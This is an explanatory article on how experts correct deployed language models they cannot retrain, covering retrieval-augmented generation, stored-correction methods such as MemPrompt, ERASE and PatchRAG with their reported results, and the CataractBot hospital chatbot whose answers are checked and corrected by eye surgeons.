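# How experts correct deployed language models they cannot retrain, in chatbots and code generation

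## What can be corrected when the model itself cannot be changed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Hospitals, software firms and shops use these models to run chatbots and coding assistants, which sometimes give wrong answers. Often an expert nearby, such as a doctor, a pharmacist or the engineer who maintains the software, knows the right answer. Getting that knowledge into the tool, so that the next person gets the right answer, takes some care because the people who run the tool usually cannot change the model inside it.

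A model's response to its input depends on its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes these as the numbers that govern how much a model prioritises different aspects of what it receives. Training sets the weights, and using the model does not change them. They contain no sentences, so nobody can open the file, find the line about a pharmacy's closing time and type in a new one. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and the model is a black box to customers, who send text and read the reply.

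The text sent to the model is called the prompt. It contains the user's question and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer (the organisation running the tool) writes once and its software places before every question. Answering a request does not change the model's weights. A user who types "no, it closes at six" may get the right time for the rest of that conversation, but the next user will get the old error unless software has stored the correction and includes it in the prompt.

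Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common way of sending text along. The deployer keeps a knowledge base, which is a collection of documents divided into passages, or chunks. When a question comes in, a component called the retriever picks out a few chunks, and the software adds them to the prompt. Many retrievers go by similarity: a separate model turns every chunk and every question into a list of numbers, and the retriever takes the chunks whose numbers lie closest to the question's. Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *STACKFEED*, a paper on rewriting documentation from error reports, put the whole arrangement in one line:

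r = M(q, Γ(q, K))

Here q is the question, K the knowledge base, Γ the retriever, M the model and r the response. Γ(q, K) is the handful of chunks the retriever returns for that question. With M fixed, r can change only if the model's input changes. The user writes q. The deployer controls K, the system prompt and, to some degree, Γ. The formula leaves out the system prompt; adding it as s gives r = M(s, q, Γ(q, K)). A correction can therefore go into s, K or the workings of Γ, or a person can correct r by hand after the model produces it.

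### What it would take to change the weights

A clinic cannot afford to retrain a large model to fix one answer, but it can afford fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the desired output. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results, while an expert who corrects a bot typically brings one fact. An engineer could rephrase that fact 200 times to produce enough examples, but would then have to check that the tuned model still answered everything else as before. Google Cloud suggests tuning for output formats, for terse or wordy styles and for tasks that are hard to put into a prompt, but a fact such as a closing time is easy to put into one.

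Many deployers cannot fine-tune their models. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service for customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Amazon's cloud service rents out models from several developers, but the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* in July 2026 was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. Anthropic retired that model from its own service on April 20, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*.

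A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when the company withdraws its base model, and OpenAI guarantees six months' notice for generally available models. The deployer loses any corrections trained into the weights, but can carry corrected text in a knowledge base over to the next model without changing it.

Model editing changes a chosen part of the weights to replace a single fact. Researchers have tried it on facts about people and places, and on functions in programming libraries that have since changed. It needs direct access to the weights, so it cannot be used on black-box models. According to the summary of past results in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), current methods reliably update the fact itself but not everything that follows from it, and retrieval or fine-tuning generally does better. A firm that runs a published model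 on its own machines has the access, but would still need staff who can edit the model and test the result.

### Where a wrong answer comes from

Suppose a clinic's bot tells a patient that the pharmacy closes at 8 pm, when it closes at 6. The knowledge base may have the wrong time or no time at all. It may have the right time, but the retriever returned a different chunk, perhaps the hours of the blood-test desk. Or the retriever may have returned the right chunk, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

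The *STACKFEED* preprint (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) describes these three sources of error and assumes an expert who monitors the system, spots wrong answers, determines which component is at fault and supplies the right answer. That is a lot to ask of one person. A pharmacist can see at once that 8 pm is wrong, but telling a bad document from a bad search means looking at the chunks the retriever returned, which is normally an engineer's job.

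The diagnosis matters because adding a fact fixes a gap or mistake in the knowledge base but does much less for a faulty retriever. In that case, the knowledge base already contained the right time, so a second copy helps only if its wording happens to be closer to the user's, and the retriever will still miss other passages. Kirtania and colleagues concede that editing documents does not fully solve this problem. If the model had the right passage and still went wrong, adding the fact again changes little. The deployer can instead reword the passage, change the instructions or move to a better model.

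Error frequencies vary from system to system. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that searches in several rounds, and traced 63.5% of that system's errors to its retrieval and generation components and the rest to its control logic. The paper named missing information in the knowledge base as the main root cause of the component failures. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct a system by adding facts, but the test questions included general trivia, and a clinic's errors may be distributed quite differently.

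*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with a search method that ranked the correct update first no matter how many other updates there were. On questions that needed two steps of reasoning, the model still scored at least 64 points below a reference run with the full context. The model's limited reasoning ability may have contributed, according to the paper, and the gap would probably be smaller with a current model. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced which of a model's internal steps contributed to each answer. When the answer was correct, the evidence had passed through deep, widely distributed steps constrained by the question, whereas wrong answers came from shallow paths dominated by the retrieved text.

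A chunk can also be lost before it reaches the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes "packing failure", in which the passage with the answer is missing from the text that the software assembles for the model. Retrieving and packing more passages may not help, because the same analysis found that better retrieval did not consistently go with better answers, possibly because extra passages make the right one harder to use.

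*Doctor-RAG* (2026) sensibly proposes repairing the earliest component that made the failure unrecoverable. It also distinguishes a reasonable search that fails to find the evidence from a search for the wrong thing. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of wrong answers labelled by type and an automatic method for labelling new ones. Such tools could do some of the diagnosis for the expert.

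### When no document holds the right answer

Much research on keeping knowledge bases current studies how a system can absorb news articles about changes in the world. Adding a new article leaves the old ones in place. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built around outdated information, found that outdated passages damaged answers far more than merely distracting ones. It also found that retrieving as much relevant material as possible conflicts with keeping outdated material out.

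The method of Li and colleagues, which they named ERASE, deals with this by revising the old entries whenever a new document comes in. Their example is an article reporting that Charles has become king after the death of Queen Elizabeth II. An ordinary RAG system would store the article beside an older entry that has Elizabeth as Scotland's head of state, and a question about Scotland might bring up the older entry. ERASE rewrites it. The knowledge base consists of short factual statements, each with a dated record of when it was true or false, and a new document d sets off three steps:

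1. The retriever finds the existing statements most similar to d.
2. A language model sorts each of them into one of three groups: d supports it, d leaves it unaffected, or d makes it false. For every statement in the last group, the model then tries to write a true replacement, using d and the retrieved statements that still hold.
3. The model extracts new facts from d and adds them.

After that, the system answers questions with ordinary RAG. Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,149 news articles and 1,409 questions, with facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024. In the preprint of the same paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that once all the articles had been added, ERASE beat ordinary RAG by 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by about 6 with Llama-3-8B.

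ERASE had more mixed results on invented conversations between two people whose lives kept changing. Where a speaker stated each change outright and the answer had changed at least twice, accuracy with Mixtral rose from 50.9% to 57.9%. On questions whose answers had never changed, it fell from 86.0% to 82.0%. Most of that loss seems to come from splitting the text into separate facts, since a version that split the text without editing it scored 82.7%. ERASE did poorly when the model had to infer a change. For example, if Bob mentions a new job, Jane is no longer his coworker, but nobody in the conversation may say so. With one such change, ERASE scored 20.1%, against 20.9% for ordinary RAG. The retriever often failed to find all the statements that needed editing, and when it did find them, the models, both small by current standards, often failed to make the edit.

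Every step of ERASE takes a document d as input, but the clinic has no such document because only the pharmacist knows that the pharmacy changed its hours. Kirtania and colleagues point to chatbots and code generation as areas where this happens. A coding assistant relies on documentation for an API (the functions that a programming library offers and the rules for calling them), and that documentation may be out of date or may never have covered the point. A compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, can at least reject a call that breaks the rules, but it can't detect that a chatbot has given the wrong closing time.

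Without a document, nothing triggers an update, and the error is found only if someone who knows the right answer sees the model give a wrong one. That person then has to write the missing text. "No, six" is enough of a correction in conversation, but a statement in a knowledge base has to make sense by itself, so it must specify which pharmacy, which days, and from what date. The deployer has nothing to check the statement against and has to trust the expert. Misplaced trust is harmful with a method like ERASE because, as Li and colleagues warn, a false statement spreads through the knowledge base just as a true one does. Once the pharmacist has written a complete sentence, it can serve as d, and everything in ERASE applies.

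### One correction in four places

Suppose the clinic's error is in the knowledge base. One sentence in the patient guide gives the weekday hours of both the pharmacy and the blood-test desk as 9 am to 8 pm. A leaflet on repeat prescriptions gives 8 pm as the latest collection time. Since Monday the pharmacy has closed at 6 pm, but the blood-test desk has kept its old hours. The bot gives a patient the wrong time, the pharmacist notices, and the clinic has to decide where to make the correction.

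Then three more people write in that evening. Ana asks when the pharmacy shuts. Ben finishes work at half past six and asks whether he can still pick up his tablets. Chloe asks how late the blood-test desk is open, which the bot has always got right. Ana's and Ben's questions need the same correction in different words, and accuracy on such questions is the system's post-feedback performance. If the correction spoils Chloe's answer, that is a regression. The likely results are these:

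| Where the correction goes | Ana (should be 6 pm) | Ben (should be no) | Chloe (should be 8 pm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single reply | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The system prompt | Right | Probably right | Right |
| A stored question and answer | Right | Depends on the retriever | At risk |
| The source document | Right | Wrong until someone edits the leaflet too | Right if the edit is careful |

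To correct a single reply, the pharmacist writes to the patient who got the wrong time. This needs no technical access and helps the person who most needs it. But it leaves s and K unchanged, so Ana and Ben get the same error.

A line in the system prompt goes out with every question, so it doesn't depend on a retriever finding it. Ben may still get the wrong time, because the leaflet with the 8 pm time may turn up in the same prompt and leave the model with two times to choose from. The line should therefore state that it overrides older documents. However, the pharmacy's hours now also go out with questions about parking, and after a few hundred corrections somebody has to keep a long, disorderly system prompt free of contradictions.

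The clinic could instead store the question "What time does the pharmacy close?" with the answer "6 pm on weekdays." Such pairs go into a memory store, a collection of past corrections that the software searches when a new question arrives. Ana's wording is close to the stored question, so she gets the right time. Ben mentions neither the pharmacy nor closing, so the search may well miss the pair and return the leaflet. Chloe's question differs from the stored one only in the name of the desk, so she may be told 6 pm if the software sends the stored answer directly whenever the match is close enough. Giving the pair to the model as one passage among several is safer, because the model can then take into account that the pair concerns a different desk.

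Editing the guide removes the error at its source, but it takes the most care. Changing the 8 to a 6 would also give the wrong closing time for the blood-test desk, so the sentence has to be split in two. ERASE allows for this kind of edit. In one example from Li and colleagues, Mary and Bob work at UPS, Mary loses her job, and the revised entry keeps Bob at UPS. Editing the guide doesn't fix Ben's answer, which comes from the leaflet. Whoever makes the edit has to find every other passage that depended on the old closing time, including those that don't name the pharmacy, and needs permission to change them all. At many organisations, the guide and the leaflet will belong to different departments. The correction lag, the time from the pharmacist's correction until the bot acts on it consistently, could therefore be weeks, whereas a line in the system prompt takes effect with the next question.

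## MemPrompt and PatchRAG, which store corrections and retrieve them for similar questions

The idea of storing corrections and searching them for each new question dates from the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI's customers could use only as a black box. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes MemPrompt, a system that gave GPT-3 a store of users' corrections.

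### MemPrompt stored clarifications

GPT-3 often misinterpreted questions. When a user wanted a word similar to "good", it might offer "wood", which only sounds similar. MemPrompt had the model include its interpretation with its answer, such as that "wood" was a homophone. A user could then spot the mistake without knowing the right answer, and would type a clarification such as "when I ask for similar to, I want a synonym".

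The software stored the clarification under the question that the model had answered wrongly. It compared each new question with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two questions point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For the word tasks, it attached the closest match's clarification to the new question only if the similarity was above 0.9. The prompt also contained a few examples of clarified questions with good answers for the model to follow.

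Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt on two kinds of word puzzle and two kinds of moral judgement. A program simulated the user and supplied the right clarification after a mistake, though in some runs only part of the time. GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of questions about synonyms, homophones and other word relations without the memory, and 98% with it. On scrambled words, its accuracy rose from 77% to 90%. Scores for moral judgements rose from 48.3 to 60.0 when the clarification was one of ten categories, and from 34.4 to 45.2 when it was free text.

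The 98% figure refers to correct interpretations. According to the paper, a correct interpretation nearly always came with a correct answer, but one of its sample outputs wrongly gives "said" as a homophone of "seeder".

Pasting the most recent corrections into every prompt, with no search, reached 80% on word relations and 91% on scrambled words, at about three times the cost. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* gives a reason to search for relevant corrections rather than paste in all of them, even though current models can read far longer prompts than GPT-3 could. On its two-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B used a lone correction about 34% of the time. With 512 updates pasted in, the rate fell to 9%, compared with 23.5% when a search picked out the relevant ones.

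Relevant clarifications were hard to find for the moral judgements, because similar wrongs can be described in very different words. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying while you are at a party are both lies, but the two descriptions share almost no words. Madaan and colleagues trained a second model to write a rough clarification for each new situation, and the software then looked for stored clarifications that resembled it. This raised the free-text score from 38.5 to 45.2. Irrelevant retrieved clarifications still accounted for 18% of the wrong interpretations in a sample. In one case, the user was glad that an ex-girlfriend looked worse than before, and the software retrieved a clarification about looking at people's social media.

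MemPrompt had little protection against wrong feedback. Its similarity threshold could exclude clarifications of unrelated questions, but not a false clarification of a similar one. The system then relied on GPT-3 to ignore whatever did not apply. Madaan and colleagues assumed that no user would give malicious feedback, but conceded that this was unlikely to hold in real use. They also worked with one user at a time, so clarifications from different users could not conflict.

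A clarification is about what a question means, so it can't supply a new fact such as the clinic's new closing time. A smaller experiment came closer to that case by assuming an expert who knew the right answers to factual questions. Whenever GPT-3 got a question wrong, the software stored it with the true answer, and for each new question it added the eight most similar stored pairs to the prompt. Accuracy rose as the memory filled. But the retrieved pairs printed in the paper are mostly about people other than the one in the question. For a question about where Scott Fitzgerald went to college, the software retrieved pairs about the colleges of Derek Fisher and Otto Frank, which show the model what kind of answer is wanted but contain nothing about Fitzgerald.

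### How PatchRAG scores a stored correction

Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied whether a corrected answer reaches later questions that need it. Their system, PatchRAG, stores each correction as a question qᵢ, a corrected answer aᵢ and supporting evidence cᵢ. For a new question q, every stored item gets a score:

Sᵢ(q) = λ · sim(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, cᵢ)

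Here sim is cosine similarity, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the stored question relative to the evidence. Bang and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments. The score does not use the answer aᵢ. The software puts the highest-scoring items into the prompt, up to five question-and-answer pairs, then adds ordinary passages and the new question. The method as described has no minimum score, so the top items go in even when none is relevant.

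Suppose the clinic has stored two corrections:

- **A.** "What time does the pharmacy close?" The answer is 6 pm on weekdays. The evidence is a note from the pharmacist: "Since Monday the counter beside the blood-test desk closes at 6 pm on weekdays."
- **B.** "Can I collect my blood-test results after work?" The answer is yes, until 8 pm. The evidence is a line from reception: "Staff hand out printed results until 8 pm."

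Ben's question about picking up his tablets after work requires A. Chloe's is about the blood-test desk, so A would mislead her. With invented similarities and λ = 0.5, the scores are:

| New question | Stored item | sim(q, qᵢ) | sim(q, cᵢ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | A (pharmacy) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ben | B (test results) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Chloe | A (pharmacy) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
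| Chloe | B (test results) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

If the software retrieves only the top item, Ben's prompt contains B instead of the pharmacy correction, A, and the bot may tell him he has until 8 pm. Chloe's prompt contains A, and the bot may tell her 6 pm. If the software retrieves both items, the model has to work out which one applies. That is manageable with two items, but in a store of several hundred corrections, A might not rank in Ben's top five.

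The pharmacist's choice of words can matter more than the engineer's choice of λ. No single λ corrects both rankings, because A outscores B for Ben only when λ is below about 0.17, and B outscores A for Chloe only when λ is above 0.75. Rewriting the evidence could correct both. If the note reads "The pharmacy, where patients collect tablets and prescriptions, closes at 6 pm on weekdays", its similarity to Ben's question might rise to 0.80, giving A a score of 0.60 and first place. Since the new note no longer mentions the blood-test desk, its similarity to Chloe's question might fall to 0.56, giving A a score of 0.59 for her and placing it behind B.

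In real systems, researchers have measured high similarity scores for requests that mean different things and low scores for requests that mean the same thing. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), a system for business reports, "DDA Revenue by channel" and "GA4 Revenue by channel" had a similarity of about 0.96, although the two revenue figures follow incompatible definitions. The system caught the difference by also comparing the exact words. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similarity of only about 0.65 between two ways of asking for Nvidia's share price, while "check email" and "send email" score as close matches. Similarity scales vary between embedding models (the models that turn text into numbers), but no single threshold would classify all of these pairs correctly.

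A semantic cache sends stored answers straight to users to save the cost of running the model. On the benchmarks in Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, a loose matching threshold led to wrong answers on 11–34% of requests, though a human check suggested that faulty labels inflated those figures. In the paper's example, a customer who wants to pause a subscription gets instructions for cancelling it. Using a second model to check doubtful matches helped only slightly on one dataset and made results worse on another, until Xin and Abouelseoud fine-tuned the checker on labelled pairs from the same dataset. PatchRAG is safer because it gives the stored pair to the model rather than sending a stored answer straight to the user.

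A deployer could also store the conditions under which a correction applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) does this for software agents. In its example, a correction fixes a database query that missed a boundary value, and it applies only if the new request includes the boundary, as with "at least". The software checks that condition before offering the correction. Correction A could be stored with the conditions "pharmacy" and "weekdays", and Chloe's question would fail the check. *COUNTERMEM* also admits a correction only after an evaluator has scored it as an improvement. An evaluator can do this for code with tests, but not for a closing time that only the pharmacist knows.

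### Correction lag and post-feedback performance

Bang and colleagues proposed correction lag and post-feedback performance as separate measures because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. If Ana immediately gets the right time but Ben never does, the lag may look short even though post-feedback performance is poor.

The definition of lag requires the system to act on a correction consistently, but the experiments measured only the time from the arrival of the feedback until the system was ready to take the next question with its updated memory or weights. This measure did not check whether the answers had changed, so a system that stored every correction but ignored it would have almost no lag. PatchRAG was also almost certain to have the shorter lag, because adding an entry to a database is always quicker than a training run. A more informative result is that the retrained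 systems could not catch up by training less. When Bang and colleagues cut the training to as little as about 5% of its steps on TriviaQA, one of the three test sets, the lag shortened but accuracy dropped sharply.

Neither measure includes the time before someone notices the error. At a clinic where the pharmacist reviews the bot's answers once a month, that delay would be far longer than the time needed to store a correction.

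### Results on three sets of questions

The tests used the small model Llama-3 8B and three public sets of questions with answers in Wikipedia: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia), and HotpotQA (questions that need two articles). Answers in the first two sets count only if they match the reference exactly, while HotpotQA answers get partial credit for overlapping words.

Bang and colleagues first filled the memory with questions and answers that Llama-3 8B had written from the documents, about 150,000 for TriviaQA. They then added the expert corrections and compared the scores before and after. The two competing methods, RAFT and Golden-only, learned from feedback by fine-tuning. RAFT trains a model on a mixture of relevant and distracting documents, and Golden-only is a simpler variant.

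| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG, no feedback | 28.7 | 67.1 | 28.5 |
| Golden-only | 35.3 → 40.2 | 75.5 → 80.0 | 43.7 → 48.1 |
| RAFT | 36.4 → 41.9 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 44.6 → 49.4 |
| PatchRAG | 36.2 → 49.8 | 76.8 → 83.9 | 44.8 → 53.2 |

PatchRAG and RAFT started with equal scores, and PatchRAG improved more on every dataset. Its largest gain was 13.6 points on Natural Questions, where RAFT gained 5.5. PatchRAG took just under half a second to answer each question, about the same as RAFT.

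PatchRAG got about half of Natural Questions wrong even though its memory held a correction for every question. Exact matching probably rejected some correct answers because they were written in a different form. The remaining errors would be cases where PatchRAG failed to retrieve the right correction, or where the model had the correction in its prompt and did not follow it.

Bang and colleagues also added PatchRAG's parts to standard RAG one at a time. On Natural Questions, using the new score for retrieval raised accuracy from 28.7 to 45.6, and also showing the model the corrected questions and answers raised it to 49.8. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from better retrieval. The share was similar on HotpotQA and somewhat lower on TriviaQA. Stored corrections seem to have helped mainly by leading the system to passages that already contained the answer.

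This limits how far the results apply to the clinic, where only the pharmacist's note has the new closing time. The smaller part of the gain, which came from reading the corrected answer itself, is closer to the clinic's situation. A deployer also needs a retriever that matches by meaning, because the corrections added only 1.0 point on Natural Questions with BM25, a standard method that matches words.

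### Wrong, blank and conflicting corrections

Experts make mistakes, write in a hurry and disagree with each other, as doctors correcting the same chatbot may. Bang and colleagues imitated this by damaging the stored corrections. In all of these tests, they also replaced the hand-picked evidence with the passage a search ranked first. That change alone lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

| Stored corrections | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
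|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| Correct answers, searched evidence | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% of answers wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% of answers wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% of answers wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| Answer left blank | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |
| Answer only implied in a long explanation | 34.7 | 77.5 | 39.8 |
| A right and a wrong answer for each question | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

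Bang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy declines gradually as more answers are wrong, but some corrections left scores lower than no correction at all. Blank corrections lowered the Natural Questions score by three points, to 33.2, and the HotpotQA score by nearly eight. Long explanations that never stated the answer outright also lowered both scores.

The paper does not explain why a blank correction does harm. It may score highly because its question matches, and so take one of the five places from a pair that would have helped. A deployer can easily prevent this by storing an item only after someone has filled in a short, explicit answer. If a reviewer only marks an answer as wrong, that mark is useful to the engineers but does not belong in the memory store.

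When a quarter of the stored answers were wrong, the score on Natural Questions fell by only half a point. The effect is less likely to stay this small in a clinic, because the model in the test usually had a Wikipedia passage in the same prompt that could contradict the wrong answer. A clinic correcting a gap in its documents has no such passage.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* tested a model of similar size without that protection. Each prompt contained an outdated text and one update. Llama-3.1-8B used the update on more than 90% of items when it included the question it answered, compared with about 10% when it gave only a labelled value. But when the update included the question and a false value, the model adopted the false value on 88% of items and never produced the true one. PatchRAG stores a question with every answer, which is the format this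 model followed most readily, whether the answer was true or false. A larger current model might resist false corrections more, especially when it has other reasons to doubt them, but it would have no such reason if the correction were about a pharmacy's closing time.

### No human expert took part

GPT-4 produced the "expert" corrections. It paraphrased each test question, then answered the paraphrase using the right evidence, which it was given. The software stored the result, and Bang and colleagues then asked the original question. They used paraphrases to stop the system from looking up a test question it had already seen. The paper describes the answers inconsistently. An appendix describes them as GPT-4's and independent of the reference answers used for scoring, but the table of stress tests labels the same undamaged answers as ground truth.

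Every test question was therefore a rewording of a question whose correction was already in memory, as in Ana's case. This fairly tests whether a correction survives rewording, and it helps explain why matching new questions to stored questions alone gained 21.0 points on HotpotQA. The experiment included no group of questions like Ben's, which differs in meaning from the stored question but depends on the same fact, and none like Chloe's, which resembles a correction that does not apply to it. The reported gains are averages over questions that each had a correction, so they do not measure how many regressions the corrections would cause on other questions.

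Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, a study of cancer-trial tables. They also simulated their corrections, but drew them from 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. The system rewrites corrections as rules, and its score on the unseen questions rose from 77.9 to 84.9. Testing on uncorrected questions also revealed a regression, in which the score on 17 questions about one class of drugs fell from 100 to 5.9 after the system reused a rule learned for a neighbouring topic. Roy Choudhury and colleagues concluded that an expert has to approve each learned rule before the system uses it.

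Bang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that real feedback may be more varied, noisy and interactive than theirs. They argue that this mainly affects how a deployer collects feedback, rather than how a correction spreads. Their stress tests suggest otherwise, since the same mechanism, given the same questions, helped or did harm depending on what the stored answers contained.

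They also don't address what happens as corrections accumulate and contradict one another. The experiments compare results at one point before the corrections and one point after, and PatchRAG has no rule for retiring old items. If the pharmacy changes its hours again in spring, the old and new corrections will have almost the same question and score. Both will probably reach the prompt, which won't show which is newer unless the pharmacist put a date in the text.

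## CataractBot, a hospital chatbot corrected by doctors

CataractBot gets its corrections from eye surgeons, who type them on their phones between patients, whereas the MemPrompt and PatchRAG experiments used programs to simulate the person giving corrections. The chatbot runs on WhatsApp at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India. It serves people having a cataract (a clouded lens in the eye) removed and their attendants, the relatives and helpers who come with them. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, describe how Microsoft researchers and hospital staff built the system on GPT-4 and piloted it. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, analyse a larger 24-week trial.

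### From one patient's question to the shared knowledge base

Hospital staff chose the documents for the first knowledge base, including consent forms, treatment guidelines and answers to common questions. In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram (2024) tested language models on questions from a cataract chatbot whose description matches CataractBot. They count 12 documents in its knowledge base, which the software split into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

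For each question, the retriever picks the three most similar chunks of text, and GPT-4 either answers from them or replies that it does not know. GPT-4 also labels the question as medical, logistical or small talk. The reply takes about nine seconds on average and carries a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. During the deployment, someone asked whether the patient could eat oily food, and the bot advised keeping to a normal diet.

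The software also sends the question and answer to the patient's surgeon, who taps Yes or No to indicate whether the answer is "accurate and complete". The surgeon can instead pass the question to a patient coordinator, who handles matters such as scheduling and insurance. Logistical questions go straight to a coordinator. The question mark becomes a green tick after a Yes and a red cross after a No, in which case the patient also gets a message to wait for a correction.

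The surgeon can type the correction in any form. The doctor who answered the question about oily food advised against it because "it can lead to cough n strain on d eyes". GPT-4 writes a new reply using the question, its first answer and the correction. The software sends this reply to the patient with a green tick.

No doctor reads the new reply before it goes out. Ramjee and colleagues left out a second check to save the experts' time, though some experts were unsure whether the bot had understood them. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that GPT-4 had incorporated all of them properly. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

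In a later experiment on a similar step, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine surgeons from Sankara's hospitals in Hyderabad and Jaipur revise answers by typing instructions to GPT-4o. Five times, the model did not carry out an instruction as intended. When one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, for example, it removed the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped the doctors catch such mistakes. CataractBot's doctors mostly supply facts, and merging those is probably easier than following instructions about sentence numbers, but they have no display that highlights the changes.

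If the surgeon has not checked an answer within three hours, the software also sends it to a second doctor. After six hours, both doctors get a reminder. Lists of overdue questions go out at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. The same process applies to coordinators.

So far, the correction has helped only one patient. At 8 pm each day, a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and answers, chooses which to add to the knowledge base and rewrites them where necessary. At 3 am, the software adds the approved pairs to a document called "expert-FAQ". The prompt presents these new entries separately from the original documents, and GPT-4 has a standing instruction to prefer the new entries if the two conflict.

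The correction therefore goes first into a single reply, r, and then into the knowledge base, K. One line in the system prompt, s, instructs the model to follow the new entry when older documents conflict with it. Nobody has to find every outdated passage, but those passages stay in the knowledge base, and the instruction helps only when the retriever finds the new entry.

A correction given on Monday afternoon can't reach other patients' answers before Tuesday morning, and it will take longer if the senior surgeon puts off the review. Until then the bot may repeat the error. Each time, a doctor will have to correct it again, and patients may act on the wrong answer while they wait.

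The software is available as an open-source platform called Build Your Own expert Bot. Microsoft's *BYOeB*, the project's code page, lists the programs that escalate questions, email the spreadsheet and update the knowledge base. Other hospitals or law firms can use the platform with their own documents and experts. Microsoft's *HealthBots* lists related bots for cancer and diabetic eye disease, as well as ASHABot, which serves community health workers and combines several experts' answers.

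### Which answers the experts accepted

The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and 49 patients and attendants sent 343 messages. Doctors approved 69.8% of the answers to medical questions, and coordinators approved 58.6% of the answers to logistical ones. One doctor estimated that each question took 15 to 20 seconds to deal with, and found this easier than answering email.

The larger deployment began in December 2023, before the pilot had ended. Coordinators signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. They sent 1,992 messages in all, including 195 that were only small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators were responsible for checking the answers to the other 1,797. A later journal version of the study, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, gives the fullest counts:

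| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent for checking | 1,268 | 529 |
| Approved | 1,065 | 282 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete | 195 | 124 |
| No verdict | 8 | 123 |

Experts approved 75.0% of the answers and marked 17.8% as wrong or incomplete. The 2024 preprint gives the approval rate as 75.96%, which does not match its counts, and the journal version corrects it. Both versions report that experts rated 84.5% of medical answers and 69.5% of logistical ones as accurate and complete, but those percentages leave out answers that nobody judged. Including them lowers the approved share of logistical answers to 53%.

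In 48 of the approved cases, the bot had replied that it did not know, so approval did not always mean that the patient had learned anything. Experts may have accepted these replies because the bot was right not to guess, or because tapping Yes was quicker than writing an answer.

Most corrections supplied missing information. Experts added new information in 65.85% of their corrections to medical answers and 30.45% of those to logistical ones. Nearly half of the responses they rejected were "I don't know". They corrected a stated fact in only 7.80% of medical corrections and 2.06% of logistical ones. Even then, the doctor was often expressing a preference, as with the oily food, rather than fixing an outright mistake.

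In 9.38% of corrections, the expert asked the patient for clarification or an identification number. The bot couldn't handle such exchanges, so a patient who sent the number might get another "I don't know". Another 4.24% of corrections directed the patient elsewhere, for example to the insurance desk or back to the hospital for an examination.

### Waiting for a doctor

Experts took an average of 160 minutes to check an answer. The software escalated 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones after they had gone unchecked for three hours. Almost all of the delay came before the expert looked at the question. Once an expert tapped No, the correction followed 1.6 minutes later on average.

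The pilot interviews help explain this. Doctors checked messages during lunch or after work, and rarely looked at their phones on days when they operated. One had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages and sometimes missed the bot's. Many patients did not mind waiting, but one attendant needed advice about eye drops due every two hours and could not use an answer that took longer than that.

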